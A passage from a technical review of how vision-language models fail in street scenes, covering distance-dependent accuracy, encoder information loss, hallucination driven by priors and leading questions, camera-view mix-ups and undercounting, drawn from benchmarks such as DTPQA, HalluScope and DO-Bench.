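Distant things are also blurrier and more often partly hidden, so a drop in accuracy with distance does not prove that size is the cause. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of size with 4,370 questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign, sorted by how much of the image the answer filled. LLaVA-1.5 answered 51% correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image, and 39% when it filled less than 0.5%. GPT-4o was less sensitive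 to size, answering 69% correctly for the largest text, 73% for medium text and 66% for the smallest.

The researchers then gave each model an enlarged crop of the answer along with the whole photograph. On the smallest text, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 10 for GPT-4o. On the largest text, it rose by only 6 and 3 points. The words were the same with and without the crop, so their size probably explains much of the difference. But the crop also removes distracting surroundings, and removes more of them when the text is small.

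Objects in street scenes are often smaller than even the 0.5% threshold. A person half a metre wide falls below it beyond about 14 metres from the nuScenes camera, and fills only 0.04% of the image at 50 metres.

### DTPQA: simple questions from 5 to 50 metres

DTPQA (Distance-Annotated Traffic Perception Question Answering) is the most direct measurement of how distance affects vision-language models in traffic scenes. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025). According to *Descriptor* (2025), which documents the dataset, the questions must matter for driving and require no reasoning, and they must be multiple-choice so that a model's writing style does not affect its score.

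The synthetic part has 9,368 questions about 8,288 images from the CARLA simulator. The same scene appears with the object at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, usually on an otherwise empty road. The real part has 9,781 questions about 7,438 nuScenes images, which are more cluttered. The researchers sorted these images into the same six distances, using the average distance when a counting question involved several people. At each distance, the possible answers occur equally often, so a model does no better than chance by always giving the same answer. The questions about presence and number also include images without people.

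Theodoridis and colleagues tested nine models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers in cars have little memory. The largest version of the Jetson AGX Orin, a common choice, has 64 GB, while InternVL3-78B needs about 156 GB for its parameters alone. They included InternVL3-78B for comparison. They also had 23 people answer each question once at each distance, for a total of 62 answers per person, so each human score for a question at a given distance is based on only 23 answers.

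The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over distances. The column for the best small model shows the highest score among the small models in each row, so it combines results from several models.

| Question | Images | Guessing | People | InternVL3-78B | Best small model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone there? | synthetic | 50.0 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 17.3 |
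| Is anyone there? | real | 50.0 | 82.6 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 22.9 |
| How many people? | synthetic | 20.0 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| How many people? | real | 25.0 | 74.5 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Walking left or right? | synthetic | 50.0 | 97.1 | 54.0 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Walking left or right? | real | 50.0 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Pavement, crossing or road? | real | 33.3 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 49.3 |
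| Which truck blinker is on? | synthetic | 33.3 | 80.4 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 41.2 |
| Colour of the traffic light? | synthetic | 33.3 | 93.9 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| Which traffic sign? | synthetic | 20.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 |

Most models' accuracy fell almost linearly with distance when they were asked whether an object was present, how many there were, or what colour a traffic light was. People's accuracy on synthetic presence questions and traffic-light questions stayed high even at 50 metres, so the original images still contained enough detail to answer them. On real images, people also did worse with distance, and some questions could not be answered fairly, for example because a pedestrian stood in the dark.

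Distance does not explain every failure. On real images, no model could tell whether a person was walking left or right even at 5 metres, where human participants were almost always correct. Signs were much easier, and the Qwen models recognised them about equally well up to 30 metres, perhaps because they are good at reading text.

#### Why accuracy falls below chance

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 22.9% on presence, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it answered "No" to almost everything. The images fall into seven groups. Six show a person, each at a different distance, so "No" is correct only for the seventh, which has no people. The published human scores fit an average over all seven groups. If scores are calculated that way, a model that always answers "No" gets 100 / 7, or about 14%.

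Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes on the real images without people. Its accuracy on the images with people was therefore

(7 × 22.9 − 100) / 6 = 10%

The other models showed the same tendency at long range. When they failed to detect anyone, they answered "No" or "Zero" instead of guessing.

False alarms were rare for the same reason. On synthetic images without people, none of the nine small models reported a person when asked whether one was present, and on real images the false alarm rate was at most 4.5%. These low rates are weak evidence of good perception, because a model that answers "No" to every question never raises a false alarm. Theodoridis and colleagues interpret them more favorably, as a sign that the models seldom hallucinate.

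People had a higher false-alarm rate than the models, at 13% on the real images. Some of these false alarms were probably correct answers, because the nuScenes annotators often left out distant pedestrians who can be seen by looking carefully.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted people best of the small models. It must have used information about the people in the images to do this, so a lack of pixels cannot fully explain why it denied that anyone was there.

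#### What rephrasing changed

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked each question in three other ways. The original presence question for synthetic images was "Are there any pedestrians crossing the road?" Replacing "crossing" with "traversing" improved every model's accuracy, raising Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 17.3% to 38.1%. Asking "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?" lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's accuracy from 53.8% to 20.6%. The researchers suspect that the word "currently" makes a "No" more likely.

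Such large changes were exceptions. Averaged over all questions, accuracy changed by 1.9 to 5.0 percentage points for the small models and by 1.3 for InternVL3-78B. Accuracy still fell with distance under every phrasing, and the question about walking direction was as hard as before.

The low false-alarm rate was less stable. When the researchers asked "Do you see any humans present in the image?", InternVL2.5-2B-MPO reported people in 47.5% of the real images that contained none, up from 4.5% with different wording. A developer who changes the wording to catch more pedestrians should therefore recheck the false-alarm rate.

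### Detail that the encoder discards

The caption "a busy street" fits a photograph equally well with or without a distant cyclist, so training on captioned images does little to help CLIP distinguish the two versions. The DTPQA paper cites work by Tong and colleagues (2024), who found pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represents differently. A language model that receives nearly the same numbers for two images has little basis for giving different answers, and VLMs often made mistakes on these pairs.

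The language model can compensate for some weaknesses of the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three VLMs with CLIP-based encoders. When they reduced the amount of context in the visual representations, the language model largely made up for the loss. But it does this by combining information from the tokens it receives, so it cannot recover a cyclist who disappeared when the image was resized.

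Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, looked for the stage at which models lose distant objects. In the CARLA driving simulator, they rendered sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They showed these to six small models, including Qwen3-VL-2B and two training versions of another model, and recorded the numbers inside each layer. For every layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers which version of the scene the model received. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

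For pedestrians at 5 to 20 metres, the probes were nearly perfect from the middle-to-late layers of the encoder onwards. At 30 to 50 metres they were less accurate. This gap had already appeared in the encoder, and the language model closed part of it. In Ovis2.5-2B, the probe's chance-corrected accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The encoder lost information about smaller objects at shorter distances. Once a truck was 20 metres away, it retained too little for the language model to identify which blinker was on.

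The method may exaggerate how much the encoder loses. To save storage, the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches in an image before training the probes. Qwen3-VL divides these images into about 8,100 patches, and a pedestrian at 50 metres occupies only a few. A patch could represent the pedestrian well and still have almost no effect on the average. Averaging is a less likely explanation for the weaker results in the language model's last layer, because the probe there also received the vector the model uses to produce its answer.

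### Detail that is encoded but not used

When a language model produces a word, it gives some visual tokens more weight than others. These attention weights show which parts of the image most directly influence the calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more weight to the region containing the answer than to other regions of the same size, and that this was equally true when they answered incorrectly. They concluded that the models locate small text but cannot distinguish its details.

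Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found a similar pattern in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. The deeper layers focused on the correct region even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model focused on the correct region but combined "logitech" with "nano receiver" in its answer, probably because the two often occur together in text. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it, which is almost the opposite of what Zhang's team concluded.

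To settle this disagreement, researchers have to examine what a token contains as well as how much attention it receives, because a model can attend to a token whether it represents a readable sign or a grey blur.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked in the model's visual tokens for the answers to questions such as "What is the color of the car?" They passed the tokens that covered the car through the part of the language model that normally turns vectors into words. If "yellow" ranked above "red" and "blue", they treated this as evidence that the tokens encoded a yellow car. One classifier combined the rankings from all layers, and another checked whether the tokens represented the car at all.

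When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered incorrectly, both classifiers found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 70.0%. Since the classifiers may find evidence where there is none, the researchers also calculated a cautious minimum:

minimum share = 1 − m / m′

Here m is the share of errors in which the classifiers detect no evidence, and m′ is the same share after the researchers add noise to the object. If the classifiers detect no evidence in any of the noisy images, m′ is 1 and the estimate needs no correction. The more evidence they still detect in those images, the lower the minimum. The minimum was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

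The researchers also increased the model's attention to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the classifiers had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their explanation, although about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. The questions were about the colour, material and shape of objects that human annotators had already marked in everyday photographs. The high percentages therefore do not show that models usually encode a distant cyclist and then fail to use that information.

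Theodoridis and colleagues used probes on traffic scenes to distinguish perceptual failure, in which the information needed to answer can't be read from the model's last layer, from cognitive failure, in which it can but the model still answers wrongly. With a truck 5 metres ahead, InternVL3.5-2B was right about the blinker 50% of the time, no better than guessing between left and right. A probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time, so the failure was cognitive. Qwen3-VL-2B and Ovis2.5-2B answered all of these questions correctly, which shows that this failure is not inevitable even in small models.

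Judging direction involves both kinds of failure. For a bicycle at 5 metres, Ovis2.5-2B was right 49% of the time and the probe 84%, so the model did not use some of the information available to it. For a pedestrian, probes on the last layer of the six models were right only 61% to 67% of the time. Most of the information about the pedestrian's direction was therefore missing or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

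A probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer. To rule this out, the researchers altered the models' internal vectors in the direction the probe associated with "no pedestrian". In at least 94% of the cases they could score, the pedestrian disappeared from the model's description while the rest stayed accurate. This shows that the models use the information when they describe a scene.

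One possible cause of cognitive failure is that similar tokens split the probability of the right answer. These models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, and variants such as "tw" can take probability away from "Two". When the researchers accounted for such variants, the gap between model and probe narrowed in some cases but not in others.

The newer small models did better on simple presence questions at close range. For pedestrians 5 metres away, their accuracy ranged from 87% for InternVL3.5-2B to 100% for DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving. A pedestrian at that distance is more than 300 pixels tall, so small size cannot explain the remaining errors. The main cause of failure therefore seems to change with distance. Close to the car, the models often fail to use information that is available, while beyond 20 or 30 metres more of that information is lost before they produce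 an answer.

### WildRoadBench: badly placed boxes

Larger and more recent models also have trouble with small targets. *WILDROADBENCH* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) tested 25 VLMs on drawing boxes around cracks, potholes, standing water and other damage in 1,061 images of Chinese roads. Drones took the images from 50 to 200 metres up, so the results apply only indirectly to street-level cameras.

A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotator's box is at least 0.5:

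IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover

| Model | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Damage not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 689 | 705 | 705 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 654 | 821 | 740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 404 | 1,140 | 990 |
| GPT-5.4 | 358 | 712 | 1,036 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, correctly located about half of the 1,394 damaged areas. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The paper breaks down results by size only for open models. None of them found more than 4 of the 56 targets smaller than 32 × 32 pixels (7.1%). Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best open model overall, found 32.2% of medium targets and 39.7% of large ones.

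In many of the failures on small targets, the model identified the right area but drew a box that was too large or slightly out of place. The IoU threshold is much harder to meet for small objects. If a 20 × 20 pixel box is 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low, its IoU is 0.39 and it fails. The same shift gives a 200 × 200 pixel box an IoU of 0.91. A model whose tokens each cover 32 × 32 pixels has to place the small box to within a fraction of a token.

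Each badly placed box also counts as both a wrong box and damage the model failed to find, so it lowers both precision and recall even if the model recognised the pothole. Street auditors who only need to know whether the road is damaged could still use the answer, but a repair crew relying on the coordinates might not find the right spot.

It is unclear how many of the low scores result from misplaced boxes, because Liu and colleagues relied on case studies and a reading of about 50 answers per model and did not count how often it happened. Some boxes may also have failed because of how the benchmark interpreted their coordinates. The paper prints a correct pothole box from Qwen2.5-VL-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-VL-8B. Doubling the coordinates of the rejected box makes it largely coincide with the correct one. If both answers refer to the same pothole, Qwen3-VL-8B may have found it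 and given its position on a different scale.

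## Why objects that are not there get described

The model that missed the cyclist in the junction photograph also reported a fire hydrant that was not there. Both errors can start from a few image patches that the model cannot identify with confidence. The objects it has learned to associate with that part of a scene largely determine whether it leaves an object out or names a wrong one.

### How an expectation outweighs faint evidence

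Suppose the model has written "Five cars are parked along the kerb next to a" and the photograph shows a thin grey post at that spot. The next word depends on the image and on the text so far. For two candidate words, Bayes' rule separates these influences:

P(meter | image, text) / P(bollard | image, text) = [P(image | meter, text) / P(image | bollard, text)] × [P(meter | text) / P(bollard | text)]

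The last factor is the language prior, or how much more likely "parking meter" is than "bollard" after these words. The factor before it is how much better the post in the image fits a meter than a bollard. In the following invented example, the model can choose only between these two terms. The post is a bollard, but captions about cars at a kerb mention meters ten times as often as bollards.

| Text so far | Post in the image | Prior odds, meter to bollard | Image odds, meter to bollard | Probability of "meter" |
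|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at the kerb | faint | 10 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 77% |
| Cars at the kerb | sharp | 10 : 1 | 1 : 100 | 9% |
| Nothing about cars | faint | 1 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 25% |

In the first row, the image evidence favours the bollard by three to one, but the model still writes "meter". Training a VLM to predict the next word of real captions pushes its probabilities towards the values this multiplication gives, although the model does not multiply as a separate step. "Meter" would be the best guess if the street resembled the training photographs, but in a city without parking meters the same guess becomes a systematic error.

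The expectation can also come from the image. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinated words, distinguishes between language and image priors. With a language prior, the question alone makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one. With an image prior, the visual context does. A visible kerb can therefore make the model expect a parking meter even if it has not yet written anything about parking.

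Several experiments show this effect of co-occurrence, the tendency of certain objects to appear together in training data. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) used photographs that contained a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and the model often reported the missing objects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training images and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for 49% of the covered objects and Qwen2-VL-2B for 94%. The larger Qwen2-VL-72B scored only 64%, perhaps because a larger language model has a stronger prior, although size made little difference for InternVL2, which scored 64% or 65% at three sizes. The test probably overstates the problem, since a person might also guess that a black patch in a row of parked cars hides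 a car.

The scores a model gave to absent objects are more direct evidence. In a photograph of a person, a bed and a remote control, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than absent objects that rarely appear with a remote control. The information needed to reject the covered objects was mostly available inside the models. Linear probes classified at least about 95% of the altered images correctly, while only 81% of the written answers were right.

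Developers cannot simply remove the prior, because it also helps models name real objects. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted the words of descriptions by how much they depended on the image. The words that the image barely affected named most of the invented objects, but also most of the real ones. Giving more weight in training to the words that depended most on the image made the model recognise more objects but also hallucinate more.

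### Expectation, misrecognition and leading questions

The model could have included a hydrant in the junction description for three reasons. It may have relied on its prior that streets often have hydrants and added one to an empty pavement. It may have mistaken a real object, such as a red bollard, for a hydrant. Or the question could have misled it, if the user had asked what colour the hydrant was and so implied that there was one.

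Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test called HalluScope to separate these causes. It has two sets of 3,000 COCO images, with four questions about each image. For a photograph of a baseball batter without a cap, the questions ask whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a cap (absent but plausible). The fourth question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" To find plausible objects, the researchers added up each candidate's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the objects in the image:

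PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If parking meters appear in 1% of all images but in 10% of those with parked cars, the fraction is 10, so the pair has a high PMI. If the two are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the images with COCO's own labels. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it rejects the false assumption.

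| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these models hallucinate mainly because of expectations and misleading questions, and only rarely because of poor perception. The drop from the third column to the fourth supports their conclusion about leading questions, since the absent object is the same in both. Their conclusion about perception is weaker, because a model needs little visual skill to reject a statue at a baseball game and much more to tell a faint bollard from a parking meter. Software also decided which objects were absent. A plausible object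 is more likely than a random one to be in the picture after all, so some of the answers marked wrong in the third column may be right.

In an experiment on free descriptions, misrecognition caused about twice as many invented objects as the model's prior expectations did. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. For each invented object, they masked the parts of the image that received the most attention and had the model write the description again. If the object disappeared, they concluded that the model had misread something ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking patch described as a bowl. If the object remained and the attention moved elsewhere, they attributed it to prior expectations, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none.

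The two results are compatible because HalluScope names the object for the model, whereas a model writing a description chooses which objects to mention. The causes also overlap. A model may label a blurred round patch a "bowl" because of the kitchen around it, just as the faint post was labeled a "meter" because of the parked cars.

Models also misrecognize objects in driving scenes. In an example from *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), a model described an advertising board of the kind common at bus stops as a street sign.

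### Why invented objects tend to come late

A model's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the words it has already written leaves less for the image. If all tokens had equal weight, LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens would receive 92% of the attention after 50 text tokens and 70% after 250. Real models do not weight tokens equally, but the image's share still falls as the text grows. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that a model depends less on the visual tokens as it writes, until later words depend mainly on the text.

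Invented objects also tend to appear later in captions than real ones. According to *IKOD* (2025), the gap was 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of caption length in eight models. Invented objects also received 0.1% to 9.7% less image attention on average, but this difference does not establish that low attention to the image causes models to invent objects.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose that real objects receive attention of 0.20 early in a caption and 0.10 late, while invented objects receive slightly more, 0.21 and 0.11. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the invented ones late, the averages are 0.18 for real objects and 0.13 for invented ones. The invented objects have the lower average although they receive more attention at both positions, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

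The researchers found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 COCO images. At most positions, invented objects received at least as much image attention as real ones. Repetition also distorted the comparison, because an object's first mention draws more attention than later ones and models repeat real objects more often. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found no systematic difference between real and invented objects in the layers where image attention peaks.

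The balance of attention also depends on the task. In *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, Zheng and Zhang (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat attended mainly to the image when they invented an object in a description, and mainly to the text when they answered a yes/no question wrongly. Low attention to the image therefore explains wrong yes/no answers better than it explains invented objects in descriptions.

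A model may instead run out of things to describe. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, cropped images to a central square with about a third of the original area. In a separate test, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the answer, which length alone would not explain. The researchers suggest that a model pushed to give a complete description adds likely objects once it has named those it can recognise. If they are right, asking for more detail about a nearly empty street is particularly likely to produce invented objects.

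Zheng and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 describe each image in response to five different prompts. About 70% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in at least two of the five answers. BetterCheck's self-check, which compares two captions of the same image, would miss such repeated inventions. All three models date from 2023, so newer ones may repeat invented objects less often.

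### DO-Bench: changing the text and the image separately

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate weak perception from misleading text by changing one while holding the other constant. They generated 124 indoor and outdoor scenes, each with one object that is unusual for the setting and placed off-centre. They also edited a typical object out of each scene. Five experts checked all the images.

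Each scene comes with ten yes/no questions. Four ask about the unusual object, which is present. One of these is neutral, and the other three start by claiming that there is no such object in the image, using "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Two more questions use enlarged views of the unusual object, first with its immediate surroundings (the cluster view) and then alone (the crop). The remaining four ask about the removed object, again with increasingly leading wording.

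Two scores summarise the answers:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ × (FN in the cluster view + FN in the crop)

PriorRobust = 100 × [1 − ½ × (A + B)]

FN is the percentage of wrong "no" answers. A is the area under the FN curve across the four pressure levels, as a share of the largest possible area, and B is the same for wrong "yes" answers about the removed object. If FN rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and 60%, A is (5 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 3, or about 32%. If B is 8%, PriorRobust is 80.

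The researchers tested 17 models, including these nine:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8 | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
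| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The commercial models, from late 2025 and early 2026, resisted misleading text much better than the open ones. Greater size alone did not improve resistance, since InternVL2.5-78B was slightly less robust than the 8B version.

PerceptionAbility can be misleading because it counts only questions about objects that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100. InstructBLIP-7B scores higher on it than GPT-5.2, but its precision and recall imply that it also answered "yes" to 463 of the 496 questions about removed objects.

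PriorRobust combines two opposite errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's precision and recall correspond to only 11 wrong "yes" answers about removed objects (2%) and 413 wrong "no" answers about present ones (56%). The wrong "no" answers often followed a prompt that said the object was absent, so DO-Bench measures susceptibility to leading statements better than it measures reliance on co-occurrence learned in training. Even if all 11 wrong "yes" answers came from the neutral questions, the model would have invented the typical object in only 9% of scenes. In HalluScope, the same model accepted 18.5% of plausible absent objects. HalluScope's less reliable labels may explain part of the gap, and so may its choice of the objects most strongly associated with each image.

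In a further test with four sizes of InternVL2.5, the researchers combined every level of pressure with every view of the object that was present. The models wrongly denied the object more often when the text was more insistent and less often when the view was closer. A closer view helped by a similar amount at most levels of pressure, so better images and better-worded questions should each reduce errors independently. A smaller set based on 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

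### Real objects in the wrong camera view

Driving systems usually have several cameras, so a model can also detect a real object, such as a cyclist, in the rear camera but report it in front. In an example from *Robust Driving QA*, a model reported a construction site in a rear camera that showed none. The researchers suspect that the model had carried it over from the front camera. A score such as CHAIR would miss this error if it pooled the objects from all cameras, because the construction site is real.

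In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such mix-ups with 4,800 questions about pairs of images. The pairs show people in everyday activities from two viewpoints. Some questions test whether a model confuses two people or objects, and others test whether it confuses the two views. For example, if a watering can points left in view 1 and up in view 2, the model has to answer four yes/no questions, one for each combination of view and direction. Guessing gets all four right 6% of the time.

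Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the questions about views. It answered 71% of the individual questions correctly but got all four right in only 28% of cases. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got all four right in 22% to 24% of cases, and InternVL3-14B in 4%.

In multiple-choice questions, the two wrong options were the description from the other view and "neither". A model guessing between them would have picked the other view in half of its errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked it in 94% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 74%, so these models were mostly using real information from the wrong image. GPT-4o chose "neither" in about three quarters of its errors. Park and colleagues distinguish such mix-ups from errors caused by a model's prior expectations, such as calling a green banana yellow because bananas usually are. A model that gives the banana the colour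 of another banana in the image is already using the image, so more attention to the image as a whole would not correct the error.

For driving, *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 122 questions about possible conflicts between road users in nuScenes scenes. In one test, the models received images from all six cameras and had to name the one with the evidence. In another, they received only the correct image and had to answer the question. In a third, they had to give both the camera and the answer. The last column of the table multiplies the first two to give the joint score expected if camera errors and answer errors are independent.

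| Model | Correct camera (%) | Correct answer from the right image (%) | Both correct (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemini | 74.1 | 89.3 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| Claude | 82.6 | 89.3 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6 | 66.4 | 43.5 | 40.9 |
| InternVL3 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 51.7 | 50.4 |

The joint scores are close to the expected ones, so the six-camera input seems to cause few errors beyond choosing the wrong camera. Models often chose the front camera when the evidence was at the side or rear, and they confused neighbouring cameras when an object was near the border between two views. Some answers were right even though the model named the wrong camera. The test has 122 questions, all about conflicts, so it can reveal such errors but cannot show how common they are in ordinary driving.

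How the images reach the model may also matter. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) combines six camera views into a single video, in two rows of three. This keeps the views synchronised, but they share the available tokens. If a developer combined still images in the same way for Gemini 4, the model's default budget of about 1,120 tokens would leave fewer than 190 for each camera.

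### HumanSightBench: the typical in place of the actual

Some recent models still describe what would be typical instead of what the image contains. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that ordinary people can answer by looking at the picture. Three reviewers had to solve each question independently, normally within 60 seconds. Although models needed only one correct answer in three attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved only 65.6% of the questions, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates because the researchers had removed questions that models found easy.

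They describe four patterns of failure, each with an example that GPT-6 Astra, Qwen-3.8-Max, Seed-Evolving and Kimi K2.6 all got wrong:

- Prior substitution: a speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". All four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts.
- Pseudo-measurement: models count rings region by region, using coordinates that do not match the picture. The correct number was 106, and their answers ranged from 16 to 171.
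- Failure to combine details: the stripes of a picture form a panda, but models judge by the ears or the colour of the stripes and answer "cat", "tiger" or "fox".
- Orientation collapse: a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and every model reports that it is looking at the viewer.

Prior substitution and orientation collapse could both cause errors in street scenes. A model might read an altered road sign as the standard version, or report that a pedestrian facing the car has noticed it. The spelling example is unusually clear evidence of prior substitution, because the letters contradict the answer and the models made the same mistake all twelve times. But each pattern rests on a selected example, and Su and colleagues do not claim to know how common the patterns are or what causes them.

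They also warn that a correct answer does not prove that a model used the right part of the image. In an example from outside the benchmark, a model gave the correct number of faulty mobile-phone stations in a table but pointed to the wrong place as its evidence. In a street scene, a model could miss one pedestrian, count a figure on a poster instead and still report the correct total.

### Low false-alarm rates in traffic scenes

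The small models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested in DTPQA rarely reported pedestrians on empty streets, even though the prior should lead models to do so because roads and pavements often appear with people.

One explanation is that the models were biased towards a particular answer, as well as towards what a scene usually contains. They tended to answer "no", whereas some early models in POPE tended to answer "yes". Rephrasing the question sharply increased one model's false alarms in DTPQA, which suggests that wording can shift the preference for "yes" or "no".

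This explanation makes the account based on priors harder to test. If a prior can favour either "yes" or "no", researchers can use it to explain almost any error afterwards. To test it, they have to measure the model's preference separately, for example by asking the same question without an image, and then check whether its errors follow that preference when the visual evidence is faint.

A yes/no question also gives a model less opportunity to invent things. The model makes one decision about an object the user chose, whereas in a description it has to choose the objects itself and keep writing. In BetterCheck, LLaVA invented hydrants and parking meters in its captions. A developer who measures a low false-alarm rate with yes/no questions therefore cannot assume that the same model's descriptions are equally reliable.

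## Why counts, areas and details come out too low

The description of the junction gave eight pedestrians instead of twelve, left out the traffic light and put the trees at about 10% of the view instead of 30%. Each error can have a different cause. The model may have failed to detect four pedestrians, recognised the traffic light without mentioning it, and seen all the trees but misjudged how much of the picture they fill. A sharper image or a direct question does not make a model better at estimating percentages.

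### How missed pedestrians lower a count

Suppose that four of the twelve pedestrians are near the camera and the model detects each of them with a probability of 0.95. The other eight are far away, and it detects each of those with a probability of 0.5. The expected count is the sum of these probabilities:

4 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 7.8

This model's count would therefore average about eight pedestrians, even if it correctly counts everyone it detects. If the detections are independent, it finds all twelve in 0.3% of such images (0.95⁴ × 0.5⁸).

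More images do not solve the problem, because the average over many such streets settles on 7.8 instead of 12.

Comparisons between streets suffer too. Take a quiet street with three pedestrians, all near the camera:

| Street | Near | Far | True count | Expected count | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7.8 | 65% |
| Quiet | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.85 | 95% |

The busy street has four times as many people as the quiet one, but the model counts only 2.7 times as many. A single correction factor cannot fix this. Multiplying the counts by 1.54 gives the right number for the busy street but gives 4.4 people for the quiet one, which has three. A proper correction requires the detection rate at each distance and the distances of the people, and a count alone includes neither. The probabilities in this example are invented, but in DTPQA most models' counts also became less accurate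 as distance increased.

Missed objects affect areas much less than counts, because distant objects are small in the image. If the near pedestrians stand at 10 metres and the far ones at 50, each far pedestrian covers one twenty-fifth as many pixels as a near one. The model then misses 35% of the people but only about 8% of the pixels they cover. Likewise, overlooking the most distant trees can hardly lower an estimate of tree cover from 30% of the picture to 10%, so the model must have misjudged the area or failed to recognise something large.

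### When models count too many

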